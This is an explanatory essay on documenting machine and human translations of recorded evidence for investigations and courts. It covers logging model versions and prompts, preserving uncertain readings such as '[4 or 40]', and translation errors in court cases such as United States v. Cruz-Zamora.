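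When an archive removes duplicates, it can lose a doubt or the means to resolve it. VSIN picks the "original" from a group of copies by length and quality. The sharpest copy may have music over the end of the number, while a blurrier one has the street sound. The archive should keep every copy and record which one the translator heard. Some copies may also have someone else's English caption printed into the picture, and anyone who opens one will read "40" before hearing the man speak.

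The second step is to listen to the footage before reading its translation. This can conflict with OHCHR's advice to mute potentially graphic footage on first viewing, which is meant to protect investigators from distress. An investigator who mutes the sound but leaves the captions on reads the machine translation first. The software should hide the captions whenever the sound is off, or someone who hasn't read them should do the listening.

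The listener also needs to hear more than the doubtful word. *Acoustic injustice* (Fraser and Loakes, 2020) explains that words which are clear in a conversation are typically unintelligible when cut out and played alone. Listeners rely on the surrounding speech far more than they realise. Someone checking the number of teachers should hear the whole clip before replaying the moment when the horn sounds.

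### Recording what the software received and returned

The third step is to save the name and exact version of each model, the date, the full prompt, the settings and everything the model returned. OHCHR asks investigators to record any software they use and, for automated tools that monitor websites, the version and the information they enter. Translation software needs the same records, because a prompt that mentions "rioters" may affect the caption.

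A missing record weakened the prosecution in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, which the US District Court for the District of Kansas decided in June 2018. A highway patrol trooper stopped a driver who spoke very little English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and the driver read the Spanish on the screen. The patrol car's camera recorded the driver's answers, but nobody saved the questions or their translations. The trooper then searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

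The driver argued that he had not knowingly agreed to the search. The trooper testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate turned the first into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which it translated back as "Can I find the car?" In the recording, the driver answers "Yeah…yeah Go Yes", but the transcript can't show which question he was answering. He had seemed confused just before, and an interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when he didn't understand. The prosecution had to prove that he had clearly consented. The judge found that it had not and excluded the drugs from evidence.

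The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate for basic information, such as a driver's name or destination. But he ruled that it was unreasonable to rely on it for consent to a search, especially when more reliable options were available.

A Texas court had reached the opposite result in 2017, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*, after an officer used almost the same Spanish phrase. But that officer had first asked in English and pointed to the trunk, and the driver opened it, which suggested he understood. The US District Court for the District of Kansas relied on this difference.

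These cases concern consent to a search under American law, not the translation of a recording, and Google's software has changed since then. But any court would have trouble judging a translation that nobody saved. A screenshot of each question would have shown what the driver read and might have helped either side.

Investigators should also save the transcript in the original language. *When machines meet gavel* (Elsayed, 2025) examined YouTube's automatic Arabic translation of a half-hour English speech at the International Court of Justice. The speech recogniser wrote "kovo" instead of "Kosovo", and the translation program copied the error into Arabic. When Elsayed corrected the English transcript, the program produced the right name, so the error came from the recogniser.

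A summary score is a poor substitute for these records. Elsayed gave the Arabic version about 99% each for terminology, accuracy and fluency, although four of its 17 errors were critical. The source was one formal speech in clear English, so an overall score could hide far more errors in a translation of street footage.

Investigators need to know where a translation service stores material before they upload it. In Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026), the legal interpreting researcher Sandra Hale warns that uploading confidential documents to free online tools is a serious breach of professional ethics. Many of these tools store or process the material elsewhere. A recording of a witness's voice needs at least as much protection as a document.

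### Storing rival readings and logging changes

The fourth step is to store every reading the system considered, with its confidence, the model version and any temperature correction. Another version could give different figures for the same recording, so a later reader can learn very little from "55%" alone.

Investigators have a legal reason to keep the translations they reject. OHCHR points out that prosecutors in many countries must give the defence anything that might help to clear the accused. If one translation of a clip has the attackers taking the teachers and another has them warning the teachers, the defence may be entitled to see both. Deleting the second to tidy up the file could damage the case, even if the first turns out to be right.

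Every later change to the translation should go in a log with the date, the old and new wording, the person responsible and the reason. The reason matters because new evidence about an event is not new evidence about what someone said. Suppose a staff list shows that the school had only four teachers. An investigator can reasonably conclude that no more than four were taken, but the translation should still read "[4 or 40]", because the sound hasn't changed. If she edits the caption to "4", a judge may think the video and the staff list independently support that number, when the caption's number actually came from the list.

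### How a quotation loses its brackets

The doubt is most at risk when people quote the caption elsewhere. In this invented example, each writer makes a small edit to the previous version:

| Where the words appear | Wording | What readers can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | They came at dawn and took the [4 or 40] teachers. | – |
| Search result | They came at dawn and took the 40 teachers. | The number may be 4 |
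| Analyst's summary | Witness: the army took 40 teachers at dawn. | The man didn't name anyone |
| Draft report | The army abducted 40 teachers. | This is one man's account |
| Chart for the judge | Abductions by the army: 40 | The figure comes from a translation |

The search index kept only the more likely number. The analyst knew that the army controlled the town, and the report's author thought "abducted" was more precise than "took", although it adds a legal conclusion. By the time the judge sees the chart, it contains three claims that the man didn't clearly make.

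Software can prevent the first loss by treating the bracketed words and the transcript link as one unit, so that copying the line copies both. Writers can prevent some of the others by choosing words that are true under every reading. "At least four teachers" is accurate whether the man said four or forty. For "[Don't go out / Go out]", a summary could state that the woman said either to go out or not to, and that the recording doesn't settle which.

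Before publication, someone who didn't write the report should compare every number, name, negation and accusation with the linked transcript. OHCHR also tells investigators to separate the content of a source from their own judgment. A report can argue that the army took the teachers, but it should give its evidence and not present the claim as something the man said.

### Why human translations need checking too

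The fifth step is to have a speaker of the dialect check the translation, but human translators also make serious mistakes. The ATA Chronicle (2024), the magazine of the American Translators Association, compares human and machine translations of secretly recorded Vietnamese conversations. The prosecution had used the human translations in an Australian heroin trafficking trial.

In one line, the speaker complains that he doesn't know how to divide something. The jury's version continues, "Divide it and I would lose damn it." After the trial, two certified translators produced a fuller version, which ends, "Each time I divide into small portions I lose (some)." The jury had not seen the words "small portions," which could matter in a drug-dealing trial.

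ChatGPT made a different mistake. The speaker swears using words that literally mean "father" and "mother", and three of the four ChatGPT versions, made in 2023 and 2024, have him losing his mother. In the fourth, he loses a part of himself. But all four include a second sentence about losing something each time, and one says that he divides it "a little" at a time. Comparing the machine's versions with the jury's could have revealed the missing words, but recognising the swearing would have required a Vietnamese speaker.

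This single example can't show whether people or machines make more errors. ChatGPT also worked from a written Vietnamese transcript, so it didn't have to make out the words in a covert recording. The ATA Chronicle article argues for using machine translation to improve this kind of work, and the comparison supports having both a human and a machine translation.

The Kansas case had a similar problem. The professional interpreter who prepared the transcript translated the driver's word *cómo* as "how". A second interpreter testified that it can also mean "what" or "what do you mean". In the English transcript, the trooper asks whether the driver understands, and the driver answers "No how". The judge had to decide whether the driver was confused, and "No, what do you mean?" would have shown much more clearly that he was.

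Errors can also add up over a long trial. Open Forum describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria in which more than 200 errors by a human interpreter came to light. Lawyers argued that the errors had distorted the evidence of an Arabic-speaking witness, and the trial continued only after a second interpreter's review and corrections to the transcripts. The account doesn't give the length of the evidence or the number of serious errors, so it provides no error rate. The case is also an imperfect guide to translating recordings, because live interpreting allows much less time.

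A check is only useful if the checker hears the audio. Suppose the recogniser has written *arba'in*, and an Arabic speaker receives only that transcript and the English caption. She will confirm that "40" is correct because she hasn't heard the horn on the recording. The record should therefore include "checked against the audio" or "checked against the transcript only", not just "checked".

The checker should also know the speaker's dialect well. Even in Australia, where dialects differ very little, Fraser and Loakes report that some people from southern Victoria can't tell "celery" from "salary", while people from the north of the state can. But telling a checker which dialect to expect can change what she hears. Fraser and Loakes describe a German experiment in which groups of listeners heard the same recording differently because their answer sheets named different regions. An archive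 can use the software's dialect label to choose a checker, but it should ask her where she thinks the speaker comes from before showing her the label.

Any passage that matters to the case needs a second, independent check by a dialect speaker. If the two checkers disagree, the archive should store both translations and show the disagreement in brackets, as it would for two readings from a machine.

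### What a court can check

Australian courts have procedures for unclear English recordings, but those procedures have weaknesses that are worse when the recording is translated. Fraser and Loakes explain that since a High Court decision in 1987, juries have been allowed to use a transcript to help follow such recordings. Detectives on the case usually write it, and the courts treat them as experts because they have listened to the recording many times. The courts expect the defence to check the transcript, and if the two sides can't agree, the judge listens as well. The judge instructs jurors to rely on their own hearing and use the transcript only as an aid.

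Fraser and Loakes object that these safeguards depend on people's confidence in what they hear, which a wrong transcript can create. Most jurors can't check an Arabic recording by ear, and the defence can't check the translation without its own dialect speaker. The English text is the only version most people in the courtroom can read, so the doubt has to appear in that text and not just in a technical annex.

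In many legal proceedings, admitting evidence and deciding how much weight to give it are separate decisions, so the brackets won't necessarily lead a court to reject a clip, as investigators may fear. OHCHR explains that international criminal courts generally admit evidence more readily than some national courts do, and that how investigators collected it affects its weight. A clip in which a man clearly says that they took the teachers is still relevant if the number is unclear. The judge can give weight to his statement that the teachers were taken and little or none to "40".

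Explaining the machine's choice is harder. OHCHR requires that either the users or the developers of automated software be able to explain it in court. Eron and colleagues ask whether any documentation could do this for a commercial model when outsiders can't see how it makes some of its decisions or what data it was trained on. The saved prompt, version and settings let another expert try to repeat the translation if the model is still available, but they don't explain why the model produced "forty".

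Investigators can largely avoid this problem by presenting a human translation made from the audio as the evidence and disclosing the machine's output as the way they found the clip. The translator can then explain in court why she wrote "[4 or 40]" and play the sound of the horn. The investigator who found the clip can testify about the search and the file. But OHCHR notes that witnesses who aren't experts can generally testify only to facts they observed themselves, and an investigator who knows no Arabic has only read the machine's output.
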